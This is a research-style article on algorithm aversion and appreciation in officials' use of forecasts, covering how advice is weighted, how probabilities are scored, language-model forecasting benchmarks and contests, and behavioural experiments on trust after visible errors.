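# Algorithm aversion and officials' trust in machine-generated forecasts

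## What officials are asked to trust, and how trust is measured

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give an algorithm's forecast less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than an equally accurate human's forecast would get. People also make the opposite mistake of relying on machines too much. Both errors now matter to governments in a new way because software built on large language models can estimate the probability of an election result, an outbreak or a given oil price within minutes. Mantic, a British start-up that sells such forecasts, has already worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

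Suppose an official believes there is a 10% chance that a neighbouring state will close its border in the next three months, and a forecasting system gives 40%. She can keep her own figure, adopt the system's or settle somewhere in between. Which choice is sensible depends on how accurate she and the system usually are, and on whether they tend to be wrong about the same things.

### Too little and too much

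According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes it as people rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of their own opinion or another person's, even when they know the algorithm is more accurate and even when they lose something by rejecting it.

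Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when one believes it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Experimenters test for it by holding the advice constant and changing only the label. People can show appreciation and still be averse in the first of the two senses above, giving a forecast less weight than its accuracy warrants. Suppose a machine's forecast warrants a weight of 0.8, and people give it 0.45 when they think a machine made it and 0.30 when they think a colleague did. They show appreciation because the machine label raised the weight, and aversion because 0.45 is still far below 0.8. Much of the apparent conflict in this literature comes from comparing results on one with results on the other.

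Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice when the user could have noticed the error. Developers told the forecasting platform Metaculus that their systems sometimes misclassified open questions as settled and then gave near-certain answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the platform's analyses, lists this among the recurring faults. An official who adopted such an answer would show automation bias if she knew from that morning's cables that the question was still open, but not if she had no means of knowing.

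All these errors are departures from calibrated reliance, which means giving a forecast the weight justified by its accuracy relative to one's own. This standard covers only accuracy, but an official may also have a reputation to protect. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) models a worker whose employer judges his skill partly by comparing his forecast with the algorithm's. If he always repeats the algorithm's forecast, he appears to add nothing, so he overrides it even when his own information is worse. This makes the combined forecast less accurate but is rational for the worker, so giving a machine's forecast little weight does not by itself prove distrust of machines.

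### The weight a forecast gets and the weight it deserves

To measure how far advice moves people, researchers can take an estimate from each person before the advice and another after it, and compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the official moves from 10% to 20% after seeing the machine's forecast of 40%, she has moved 10 of a possible 30 points, so the weight is one third. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the machine, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its figure. The weight can also fall outside that range; for example, it would be about −0.17 if she dropped to 5%. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the divisor is zero, and unstable when the two are close. Someone who goes from 38% to 40% on advice of 40% may only be rounding, but still gets a weight of 1.

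Judging whether one third is too little requires a benchmark, and studies of reliance do not always supply one. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), for instance, studied what makes people rely on an algorithm and expressly set aside whether that reliance was appropriate.

The simplest benchmark comes from the arithmetic of combining estimates. Take two forecasts that are unbiased, so that neither runs too high or too low on average. Write *h* for the size of the human's typical error (its standard deviation), *m* for the machine's, and *r* for the correlation between the two errors. If the final estimate gives weight *w* to the machine and 1 − *w* to the human, its mean squared error is

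(1 − *w*)²*h*² + *w*²*m*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rhm*

and this is smallest when

*w* = (*h*² − *rhm*) ÷ (*h*² + *m*² − 2*rhm*)

Suppose the official's typical error is 20 percentage points, the machine's is 10, and their errors are uncorrelated. The best weight on the machine's forecast is then 20² ÷ (20² + 10²), or 0.8, so the official should have moved from 10% to 34%. Over many such cases, her typical error would be about 13.7 points if she moved only a third of the way to the machine's forecast, 10 if she copied it, and 8.9 if she used the best weight.

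Now suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because she and the machine draw on the same newspapers. The formula then gives the machine's forecast a weight of 300 ÷ 300, or 1.0. Her own estimate no longer improves the result, because it shares many of the machine's errors and adds larger ones of its own. If the error sizes are reversed, so that she is the more accurate forecaster, the machine's weight falls to 0.2 if the errors are uncorrelated and to 0 if their correlation is 0.5. A weight of one third is therefore too low when the machine is more accurate and too high when she is.

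*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* also repeats the common claim that a person with machine advice can do better than a person alone only by telling correct advice from incorrect. That seems right when the person must accept or reject the advice, but it is too strong for probabilities, which can be combined. In the uncorrelated example, the mixture beats both the official and the machine, even though she can't tell which of them is wrong on a given day. Being able to tell would help further.

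In practice, *h* is the number officials are least likely to know. Few keep a scored record of their predictions, and people's impressions of their own skill are a poor substitute. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) treats both aversion and appreciation as part of the wider problem of appropriate reliance, and argues that an illusion of competence can stop people from relying on AI systems when they should.

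### The older record of statistical rules

Well before language models existed, research suggested that human experts made larger errors than statistical formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions about people with those of simple formulas, and the formulas usually did as well or better. Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that even crude formulas with unoptimised weights could match expert judgement. Later reviews broadly supported these findings, with experts clearly outperforming formulas only occasionally. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* cites Meehl and Dawes as evidence that algorithmic prediction is superior "in many contexts", and notes that people still underuse algorithmic advice.

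It is less clear how far this applies to the official's border crisis. The classic rules worked on recurring cases, such as patients or parole applicants, with the same few facts recorded about each, whereas border crises have no such standard record.

### Scoring a probability

The "error" of a probability is also harder to define. If a forecast puts the chance of the border closing at 40%, neither outcome shows that 40% was right. Only a series of forecasts can show that, and there are two usual ways to examine a series.

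The first is calibration, which means that events given a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Calibration matters to anyone who has to act on a stated number, but a calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. If borders of this kind close in one quarter out of ten, someone who answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no warning of any particular closure. Calibration is also slow to check for the rare events where warnings matter most. A hundred forecasts of 1% should yield one event and a hundred forecasts of 3% should yield three, so a modest record can hardly show which probability was right.

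The second is the Brier score, which rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. A 40% forecast that the border will close scores 0.36 if it closes and 0.16 if it stays open. Lower scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Because many people find this scale awkward, the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a converted version, the Brier Index, in March 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that always answering 50% scores 50% on this index and perfect foresight scores 100%.

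The Brier score is related to the weights above. On any one question, the expected score is the uncertainty that nobody could remove plus the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability. When two forecasters answer the same questions, that uncertainty is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. An official with a typical error of 20 points and a machine with one of 10 should therefore differ by 0.04 − 0.01, or 0.03, in their average Brier scores. An office that has kept both sets of forecasts can skip the formula and test which mixture would have scored best on its past questions.

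Poor calibration can often be corrected. A standard statistical method fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes, then uses it to stretch or shrink new probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that this method improved the Brier scores of the automated forecasters on Metaculus by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

### Language-model forecasters in late 2026

A language-model forecaster uses a large language model to research a question and return a probability, usually with a written rationale. The system from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, retrieves recent material and filters it for relevance. Several models then forecast, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final figure. Metaculus runs simpler bots on a single prompt. Before the model gives a percentage, the prompt asks for the time remaining, the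 outcome if nothing changes, one scenario for "no" and one for "yes", with extra weight on the status quo.

Much of the interest in machine-generated forecasts comes from their speed and low price. The Hindustan Times reported that a forecast from human superforecasters, the small group with the best records in forecasting tournaments, sometimes costs more than $10,000 and takes a week. FutureSearch, one of the new firms, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars.

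The claim that such systems are now as accurate as the best humans rests largely on ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and templates generate the rest from data series on subjects such as conflict, economic indicators and share prices. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The statistical test assumed equal accuracy, and the results did not justify rejecting that assumption (the p-values were 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others). Failing to find a difference does not establish equality, and the institute wrote only that the systems had "likely" reached parity. It also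 conceded that it had last polled its superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* focused on that concession, objecting that the human figures came from superforecasters working largely alone and with minimal updating, whereas they normally forecast in teams and revise as news arrives. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is sound.

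*The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), compares forecasts on ForecastBench's market questions with the market price, which both the human and machine forecasters were shown. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 scored significantly worse than the price, and after a correction for the number of tests, none, human or machine, demonstrably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the Brier Index without the price, hardly better than coin-flipping, and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored about 70.9.

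A machine that is as accurate as its ranking suggests may still add little to an official's own forecast if their errors are correlated. Suppose she already follows the prediction markets and is as accurate as the machine, both with typical errors of 15 points. If their errors were independent, averaging the two forecasts would reduce her typical error to 10.6 points. If the machine's forecasts mostly repeat the market prices she has already read, and the correlation between their errors is 0.9, averaging reduces it only to 14.6.

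Live contests are a second line of evidence. On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. The Cup is a seasonal competition with hundreds of entrants, and its questions included whether an American state or an EU country would restrict data-centre development and how much Brent crude would cost. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to the Hindustan Times. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, according to the same article. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, called recent tournament successes of this kind "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions."

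Metaculus also runs a more direct comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer 2026 round, a gap well within chance, though individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a track record should be attributed to a particular system rather than to "AI forecasters" in general.

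These results make it hard to defend giving the best systems almost no weight by default on questions like those in the contests. But officials' questions often differ from these. The Cup's questions extend about four months ahead, while many institutions plan over years, and competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check their accuracy over such periods. ForecastBench accepts only yes-or-no questions, while Good Judgment says most of its clients want a spread of possible outcomes, with reasons. The contests also do not test whether a forecaster can identify the question worth asking.

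Officials also need to know what will happen if they take a particular action, and the evidence on such forecasts is thin. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that AI systems the institute had tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a good conditional forecast can mislead. A border may be more likely to close in the months after a government recalls its ambassador only because governments recall ambassadors when relations are already bad. An official deciding whether to recall an ambassador needs to know what effect the recall itself would have, and no contest has yet scored machine forecasts of such effects.

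## Experiments on trust after a visible error

Any forecasting system that officials use for long enough will make a visible error. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) report the best-known experiments on how people react to such errors in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five studies, they asked people to stake money on the forecasts of either a statistical model or a human. In most of the studies, only some participants had seen the model make forecasts beforehand.

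### Betting on a model after watching it

In Study 1, 361 people at a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. They saw facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, essay quality and work experience, and forecast each one's percentile in the class on a measure that combined grades, classmates' respect and early career success. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data.

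The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and after each one saw their own forecast, the model's forecast and the true percentile. Another group saw only their own forecasts and the true percentiles, and a third saw only the model's forecasts and the true percentiles. The control group had no practice. Before forecasting for ten more applicants, everyone had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They earned $1 for each counted forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

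Study 4 repeated this with 354 people, except that the human alternative was a stranger who had taken part in Study 1. Studies 3a and 3b took place online, with 410 and 1,036 people, and used a task on which the model had a much bigger advantage. Participants forecast where each American state ranked by number of departing airline passengers. After ten practice rounds, they made one paid forecast, which earned $1 if perfect and 15 cents less for each rank of error.

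Betting on the model was the better choice in every study, but people who had seen it forecast were less likely to do so. The table shows how much lower the share betting on the model was among people who had seen both forecasters than among people who had not seen the model's results. These differences are estimates from the published test statistics and assume that about half of the people compared chose the model. The confidence ratings are on a five-point scale, and the comparison is between the control group and the group that saw both forecasters.

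| Study | Human alternative | Human's extra error in practice | Drop in share betting on the model | Confidence in the model | Confidence in the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students) | Oneself | 15% | about 41 points | 3.04 → 2.63 | 2.70 → 2.66 |
| 3a (airlines) | Oneself | 97% | about 13 points | 3.40 → 3.29 | 2.85 → 3.03 |
| 3b (airlines) | Oneself | 90% | about 16 points | 3.75 → 3.36 | 2.92 → 2.90 |
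| 4 (students) | A stranger | 15% | about 24 points | 3.30 → 2.87 | 3.11 → 2.97 |

Each person gave ratings only once, after the bet, so the "before" and "after" ratings come from different people, and the arrows do not show anyone changing their mind.

Study 2 showed all 206 participants both forecasters and varied the payment rule. Fewer people chose the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles earned the dollar. Their confidence in the model was about the same as under the stricter rules, but their confidence in themselves was higher (3.20 versus 2.67). So people can reject a model because the task looks easy, even when their opinion of the model hasn't fallen.

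### Whether the same mistake costs a machine more

Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans who make the same mistake. In their studies, however, the model's mistakes were smaller on average than the humans'. They based their conclusion on the finding that watching the model lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this effect, while watching the human lowered confidence in the human only in Study 4. Watching the human also did not make people significantly less likely to bet on the human.

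In Studies 1, 3a and 3b, however, the human forecaster was the participant. Most people have a settled view of their own judgement, and 10 or 15 practice forecasts may do little to change it. When the human was a stranger, the loss of confidence in the model was closer to the loss of confidence in the human. Compared with the control group, people who had watched only the stranger rated their confidence in the stranger 0.32 points lower, and people who had watched only the model rated their confidence in the model 0.44 points lower. That difference is weak evidence for a general law about trust in machines and humans, although the drop in bets on the model in Study 4 is still substantial.

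The practice rounds were also short and noisy. In Study 1, only 61 of the 90 people who saw both their own forecasts and the model's saw the model do better over their 15 applicants. The other 29 had some reason to prefer their own forecasts. Leaving out such people did not remove the effect in Studies 1, 3b and 4, but in Study 3a the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.11).

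Some of the lost confidence was justified. Control participants in Study 1 guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, but its winnings imply a rate of about 18%. Participants who had watched only the model make forecasts guessed 28%, which was closer but still too high. The control group also overrated their own forecasts, but by less, guessing 37% when the actual rate was about 14%. Confidence in the model therefore had more room to fall. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) points out that the control groups in the original experiments had preferred the algorithm.

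Participants' bets are harder to justify than their confidence ratings. In Study 3b, those who had seen both the model and themselves forecast were more confident in the model, but they were less likely to bet on it than participants who had not seen it forecast. Even among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% bet on it if they had seen it forecast, compared with 63% if they had not. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, so the model had to be clearly better to be chosen, a disadvantage that its accuracy did not warrant.

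A fairer test of "the same mistake" would give two groups identical advice and change only the adviser's name. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2020) did this with 452 people, who imagined managing a call centre and forecast the number of incoming calls. The adviser was called either "prediction software" or an "industry expert". Some participants practised for eight rounds without the adviser, while others saw its forecast and the true number each time. The researchers then measured the weight of advice in a ninth, paid round.

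| Adviser's description | Record not seen | Seen, with steady errors | Seen, with shrinking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 74.6% | 39.9% | 63.6% |
| Industry expert | 58.0% | 64.2% | 54.9% |

Seeing steady errors reduced the weight people gave the software by 35 points but did not reduce the weight they gave the expert. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, so this is better evidence for the asymmetry than the original studies provide. It is still not overwhelming, because each group had only 68 to 89 people and the direct comparison between 39.9% and 64.2% fell just short of statistical significance.

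The lower weight was closer to the right one than the weight it replaced, although Berger and colleagues treated it as a problem to fix. They had set the steady adviser's average error at 5.5% to match people's own in a pretest. When two unbiased forecasters have errors of equal size, the formula for combining forecasts gives each a weight of 50%, however correlated their errors are, short of perfectly. By that standard, people gave the unseen software about 25 points too much weight and the familiar software about 10 points too little, while they continued to give the familiar expert too much.

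### The size of the error

The drops in the first table are smallest where the model's advantage was largest. This could be a coincidence, because the studies differed in their participants, tasks and pay, but separate experiments suggest the same pattern. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes tests in which researchers told people the size of a forecaster's previous error. Aversion to the AI disappeared as its stated error became smaller, or as the human's became larger. When the stated errors were equal, people did not abandon the AI.

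The paper's explanation is that people compare the machine with what they expect of a human. They lose trust in it when its error is larger than the one they imagine a human would make, even if it has done no worse than they expected of a machine. This could reconcile the result with the call-centre experiment, in which each participant saw only one adviser. Those judging the software had to imagine how well an expert would have done, and people usually overestimate human accuracy.

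If so, an office that publishes a machine's errors should also publish its analysts' errors on the same questions alongside them. The business-school studies suggest that a few examples would not be enough. Participants in those studies saw both records, but only as 15 noisy cases, and had to work out for themselves which forecaster was ahead. A stated average over a long series is easier to use.

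### Why an error does so much damage

One proposed explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Control participants in Study 3b expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right and the participants got 2. Such a large disappointment must reduce trust in the model somewhat, but it cannot explain why people preferred the human, because every group still thought the model was more likely than the human to rank a state exactly right.

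Later work by Dietvorst offers a reason why high expectations count against an algorithm but not against a person. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, he argues that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets some target, when they should ask whether it does better than the human. In one of his studies, people who believed that the algorithm would beat them still kept to their own forecasts after learning that it usually missed their target, without asking whether their own forecasts would meet it. This would also explain why people who were equally confident in the algorithm and the human mostly chose the human.

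In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) found over nine studies with 4,820 participants that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. For example, Chicago Booth explains, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels greater than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. People with this attitude will accept some very bad forecasts for a chance of an excellent one.

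People can favour the worse forecaster if their displeasure grows more slowly than the size of the error. Suppose that displeasure equals the square root of the error. An algorithm that is always off by 4 then causes a displeasure of 2 each time. A human who is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half causes an average displeasure of about 1.6. Yet the human's average error is 5, compared with 4 for the algorithm, and the human's average squared error is 50, compared with 16.

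Dietvorst and Bharti gave people tasks that varied in unpredictability and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that followed the best possible strategy. As the task became less predictable, both people and the algorithm became less likely to give a near-perfect answer, and more people chose their own forecasts. Some did so while accepting that the algorithm was better on average. In other experiments, people choosing between two models with the same average performance preferred the one whose performance varied more, so this preference for variability does not depend on a dislike of machines.

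This finding does not fit easily with the 2015 data, in which people thought the model more likely to be perfect and still bet against it. The two mechanisms probably operate in different situations. People who want a near-perfect answer will favour the human only when they believe human judgement is more likely to produce one. They seem more likely to believe this in an unpredictable field that they think they know well, which is the position of many officials more than of people guessing at airline traffic.

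### Evidence that a machine can learn

People also tend to believe that machines, unlike humans, do not learn from mistakes. Participants in the 2015 studies rated the human well ahead of the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Reich and colleagues found that this belief affects trust. They told participants about either a psychologist or an algorithm whose personality assessments were right 80% of the time. People trusted the psychologist more (4.99 against 4.62 on a seven-point scale), and a statistical analysis linked the difference to the belief that the psychologist could learn.

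In their next experiment, with 400 people, some participants read instead that accuracy had been 60% over the first three months, 70% over the first six and 80% over the first year. Trust in the algorithm rose from 4.48 to 5.00, level with trust in the psychologist, which did not change. However, the improving record was also slightly better. If the number of assessments was steady, an adviser who was right 70% of the time over the first six months and 80% over the whole year would have been right 90% of the time in the second half. A reader who noticed this had good reason to trust the adviser more. That cannot be the full explanation, because the same figures did not raise trust in the psychologist.

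The call-centre experiment avoids part of this difficulty. The improving software began with an error of 12%, and its average error over the eight rounds was higher than the steady software's (6.3% against 5.5%). Both had an error of 4.5% in the last practice round. People still gave the improving software 63.6% of the weight and the steady software 39.9%. If they expected the improving software's error to stay at about 4.5% while their own was 5.5%, a weight of about 60% would have been right, assuming independent errors.

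Promising to do better seems to restore less trust than visibly improving. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a paper on chatbots, cites research on robots that failed repeatedly. No apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust in those robots, but visible improvement raised it above its original level. The equivalent for a government forecasting system would be a dated record of its scores before and after each change. A supplier could easily abuse such a record by showing only the period when the scores improved.

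### When the erring adviser is a language model

Most of these experiments used statistical models, or software that gave only a number, whereas a language model can also argue for its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with a language model acting as an adviser and answer again. The researchers controlled how often the model was right by telling it which answer to defend. In the fifth discussion, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer.

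In Experiment 1, participants learned the correct answer after every conversation. When the model had been right on all four earlier questions, 95% of them adopted its answer on the fifth. That share fell to 80% when the model had been right on two, and to 61% when it had been wrong on all four. Experiment 2 was the same except that participants did not learn the correct answers. The figures were then 90%, 88% and 89%, so the model's earlier errors made little difference.

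In those experiments, people were unsure of the answer to the fifth question. Experiment 3 instead used a question that each person had already answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, 67% of participants abandoned the right answer under the model's influence if its record was perfect, and 21% did if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

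Experiment 4 compared the language model with human advisers, who were other participants following the same instructions. Everyone received feedback. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after two right and two wrong answers. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, but 94% of those who talked to the model judged it to be an AI.

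This looks like the asymmetry found in 2015, with the machine losing 35 points after a mixed record and the human losing 6. Yet the machine with the mixed record still persuaded at least as many people as the equally unreliable human, because it started higher. On the first question, before it had any record, it persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, against 50% for the humans. A machine can therefore lose trust faster than a human and still be trusted as much or more. And on a question with two options, an adviser who is right half the time does no better than chance, so that record gives no reason to change one's answer.

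Some of the model's advantage may have come from its longer messages, which were about four times the length of the humans'. The questions also had known answers, so these were not forecasts, and the researchers had instructed the model to mislead. But the comparison between immediate feedback and none is relevant to governments. An official who asks whether a border will close within three months may wait that long for the answer, and will have read dozens of other forecasts by then. Until then she is closer to the participants in Experiment 2, whose trust in a bad adviser stayed high. Jones and colleagues found that reliance began high and fell only on evidence of error, and an official could easily go from too much trust to too little after the first miss she notices.

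### What counts as an error in a probability forecast

The participants in these experiments could see how wrong an adviser had been. A forecast that a student would finish at the 60th percentile is off by 15 percentile points if the student finishes at the 75th. A single outcome does not show the error in a probability forecast in this way. If a system gives an 8% chance that a border will close, and it closes, the forecast may look wrong, but such events should happen about one time in twelve. If an official receives 20 well-calibrated forecasts of 8% on unrelated questions, there is an 81% chance that at least one of the events will happen and look like a mistake, even though the system has made none.

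The closure is still evidence about the system. Suppose she was 90% sure that when the system forecasts an 8% risk, such events happen 8% of the time, and thought there was a 10% chance that they happen 24% of the time. The closure is three times as likely if the system understates the risk, so she should raise the probability that it does from 10% to 25%. Each later 8% forecast that passes without an event should lower that probability a little, and six of them bring it back to about 10%.

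An extreme forecast is much easier to discredit. Suppose the system had forecast a 0.1% risk, and the official had allowed a 1% chance that it had misread the question, in which case the true risk was 20%. After the closure, the probability of a misreading would be about 67%. A single surprise therefore justifies an inquiry into a forecast of 0.1%, but gives very little reason to change one's mind about a source that forecast 8%.

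The preference for near-perfect answers could do particular harm when forecasts are probabilities, although the experiments described above did not test this. If the true chance of a border closure is 8%, an adviser who flatly says that the border will not close is exactly right 92% of the time, while the system that says 8% is never exactly right. The adviser is also closer to the outcome on average, missing by 8 percentage points against the system's 14.7. The system does better only on a measure that gives more weight to large misses, such as the Brier score (0.0736 against 0.08, where lower is better). An official who judges sources by how often they were "right" will therefore come to prefer the adviser, who never warns her of a closure.

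Successful forecasts are just as easy to misread. Dietvorst and colleagues recalled that journalists celebrated Nate Silver's election model in 2012 after it picked the winner in all 50 American states, and doubted that the enthusiasm would extend to algorithms with less perfect records. A probability forecaster's perfect record is partly luck. Someone who correctly gives the leader an 80% chance in each of ten independent contests should expect two leaders to lose, and will see all ten win only about one time in nine.

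## Experiments comparing machine advice with human advice

An official who starts using a new forecasting system has not yet seen it fail. The weight she gives its first forecasts may depend simply on knowing that a machine made them. To measure that effect, experimenters give all participants the same advice but randomly label it as coming from an algorithm or a person. Any systematic difference in the weight of advice must come from the label.

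In the call-centre experiment by Berger and colleagues, participants who had seen no track record gave more weight to the software's advice than to the expert's.

### Lay people and the word "algorithm"

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports the best-known experiments of this type. In separate experiments, lay people made a numerical estimate about a picture, forecast the popularity of songs and forecast romantic attraction. On all three tasks, they followed the advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference held whether people saw the two kinds of advice together or separately, but it was weaker among professionals who forecast regularly.

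The lay participants may have been responding reasonably. Someone who believes that algorithms usually estimate better than strangers should give an algorithm's number more weight, and the participants could not have known that the two numbers were equally good. Their response also depends on whom they imagine "a person" to be, since a specialist's estimate deserves more weight than a passer-by's. A label experiment measures these expectations but cannot show whether they are justified.

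### Using an adviser and choosing one

These results largely agree with those of the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues for people who have not seen how a model performs. The two papers seem to conflict because participants in the 2015 experiments bet against a superior model. But that effect depended on watching the model make errors, and Logg and colleagues gave their participants no feedback on the advice.

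The experiments also asked people to do different things. Giving advice some weight is easier than relying on it entirely, and Logg and colleagues found that algorithm appreciation weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The same opinion of a machine can produce both results. Suppose an official's typical error is 20 percentage points, and she believes that the machine's is 24 and a colleague's is 35. If all the errors are independent, she should give the machine's forecast a weight of 0.41 when averaging it with her own, and the colleague's a weight of 0.25, so she would show appreciation in a label experiment. If she had to choose a single forecast, she would choose her own, because she thinks it is the most accurate. For unbiased forecasts, the best weight on a machine exceeds one half only when the machine is the more accurate forecaster, so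 anyone who sensibly gives it less than half the weight would also choose their own forecast over the machine's.

That cannot explain the 2015 study in which the human alternative was a stranger. There, seeing the model's errors must have made the difference.

Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* relays another proposed explanation, that Logg and colleagues studied decisions made for other people, while researchers on aversion studied decisions people made for themselves. This fits some of the literature, such as studies of patients choosing between a doctor and a machine. It doesn't fit the 2015 experiments, whose participants forecast airline traffic and other people's class rankings. Officials also forecast mostly on others' behalf, so the distinction would not explain much about how they respond to machine advice.

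In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann argued that people rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective (based on opinion or intuition) than for tasks that seem objective (based on measurable facts). They also found that people's view of a task can change, and that describing it as more objective increased their trust in an algorithm.

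In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people preferred the algorithm's advice even when forecasting romantic attraction, a highly subjective topic. One possible reason is that they were forecasting a number, which can be right or wrong, rather than choosing a partner. Whether a border closes is likewise a matter of fact, but an official may feel that predicting it requires a sense of how a particular president thinks. If Castelo and colleagues are right, she will give a machine more weight when her office describes the task as estimating a frequency than when it describes it as reading a leader's intentions. The machine is equally accurate under either description, so the change in weight could move her closer to calibrated reliance or further from it.

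### The City Manager Game

Few experiments have compared machine and human advice on questions like those a public body faces. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes one, the City Manager Game. Its 69 players took part online as an assignment for a university course and were not officials.

In each round, a player read a card about a municipal problem, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive, and made a forecast. The player then saw advice and submitted a final forecast, which counted for three quarters of the round's score. The researchers attributed the advice to an "enterprise AI" that served as the city's decision-support system, a "personal AI" that served as an outside assistant, or a human expert. They had written all the numbers in advance, so no AI system or expert made a forecast.

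When players had a single adviser, the fitted weight on the advice was 0.65 for the enterprise AI and 0.55 for both the personal AI and the human expert. These figures don't establish that players preferred the enterprise AI, because the 95% confidence intervals were wide and mostly overlapped (0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the expert). All players also met the advisers in the same order and on different tasks. The expert appeared only after players had received four rounds of advice from the two AIs and had seen the outcomes. The difference in weights could therefore come from the tasks or from what players had learned by then.

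The order reversed when Liu and Sinchaisri computed the weight of advice in each round and averaged it for each player. The human expert's average was 0.44, the personal AI's 0.41 and the enterprise AI's 0.38, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The two methods disagree because the fitted weight counts a round more heavily when the advice is far from the player's first forecast. If a player moves 20% of the way toward advice that is 10 units away and 70% of the way toward advice that is 100 units away, the simple average is 0.45, but the fitted weight is about 0.70. In the game, the fitted weights were higher than the averages for every adviser, which suggests that players moved proportionally further when the advice was further from their own view.

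In two more rounds, players saw advice from both AIs. The fitted weights were then 0.35 on the player's own forecast, 0.37 on the enterprise AI and 0.28 on the personal AI. The two AIs' combined weight was 0.65, the same as the enterprise AI had received alone. Adding the personal AI seems to have mainly reduced the weight on the enterprise AI and left the weight on the player's own forecast unchanged, although the comparison is between different tasks.

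This matters to a government forecasting unit whose readers also consult a chatbot. Suppose an official starts with an estimate of 10%, her chatbot says 20%, and the unit believes the true probability is 40%. With the weights from the game, the unit would have to announce 84% to bring her to 40%. If she had not consulted the chatbot, the same announcement would take her to about 58%. Liu and Sinchaisri show mathematically that an adviser who wants to steer the final estimate has an incentive to exaggerate in this way, and that no single announcement can bring both people who consult another AI and people who do not to the intended estimate. With these weights, the unavoidable error is greatest when the chance that a reader consults the chatbot is about 58%.

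The researchers also tried a crude version of this strategy by setting the enterprise AI's advice so that its error exactly offset the personal AI's. Players' average final error was 24.9 with the offsetting advice and 30.3 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A real forecaster could not do this, because the researchers used the true answer to construct the advice. A unit that exaggerated would also ruin the calibration of its record, which is the main thing that could justify giving its forecasts weight.

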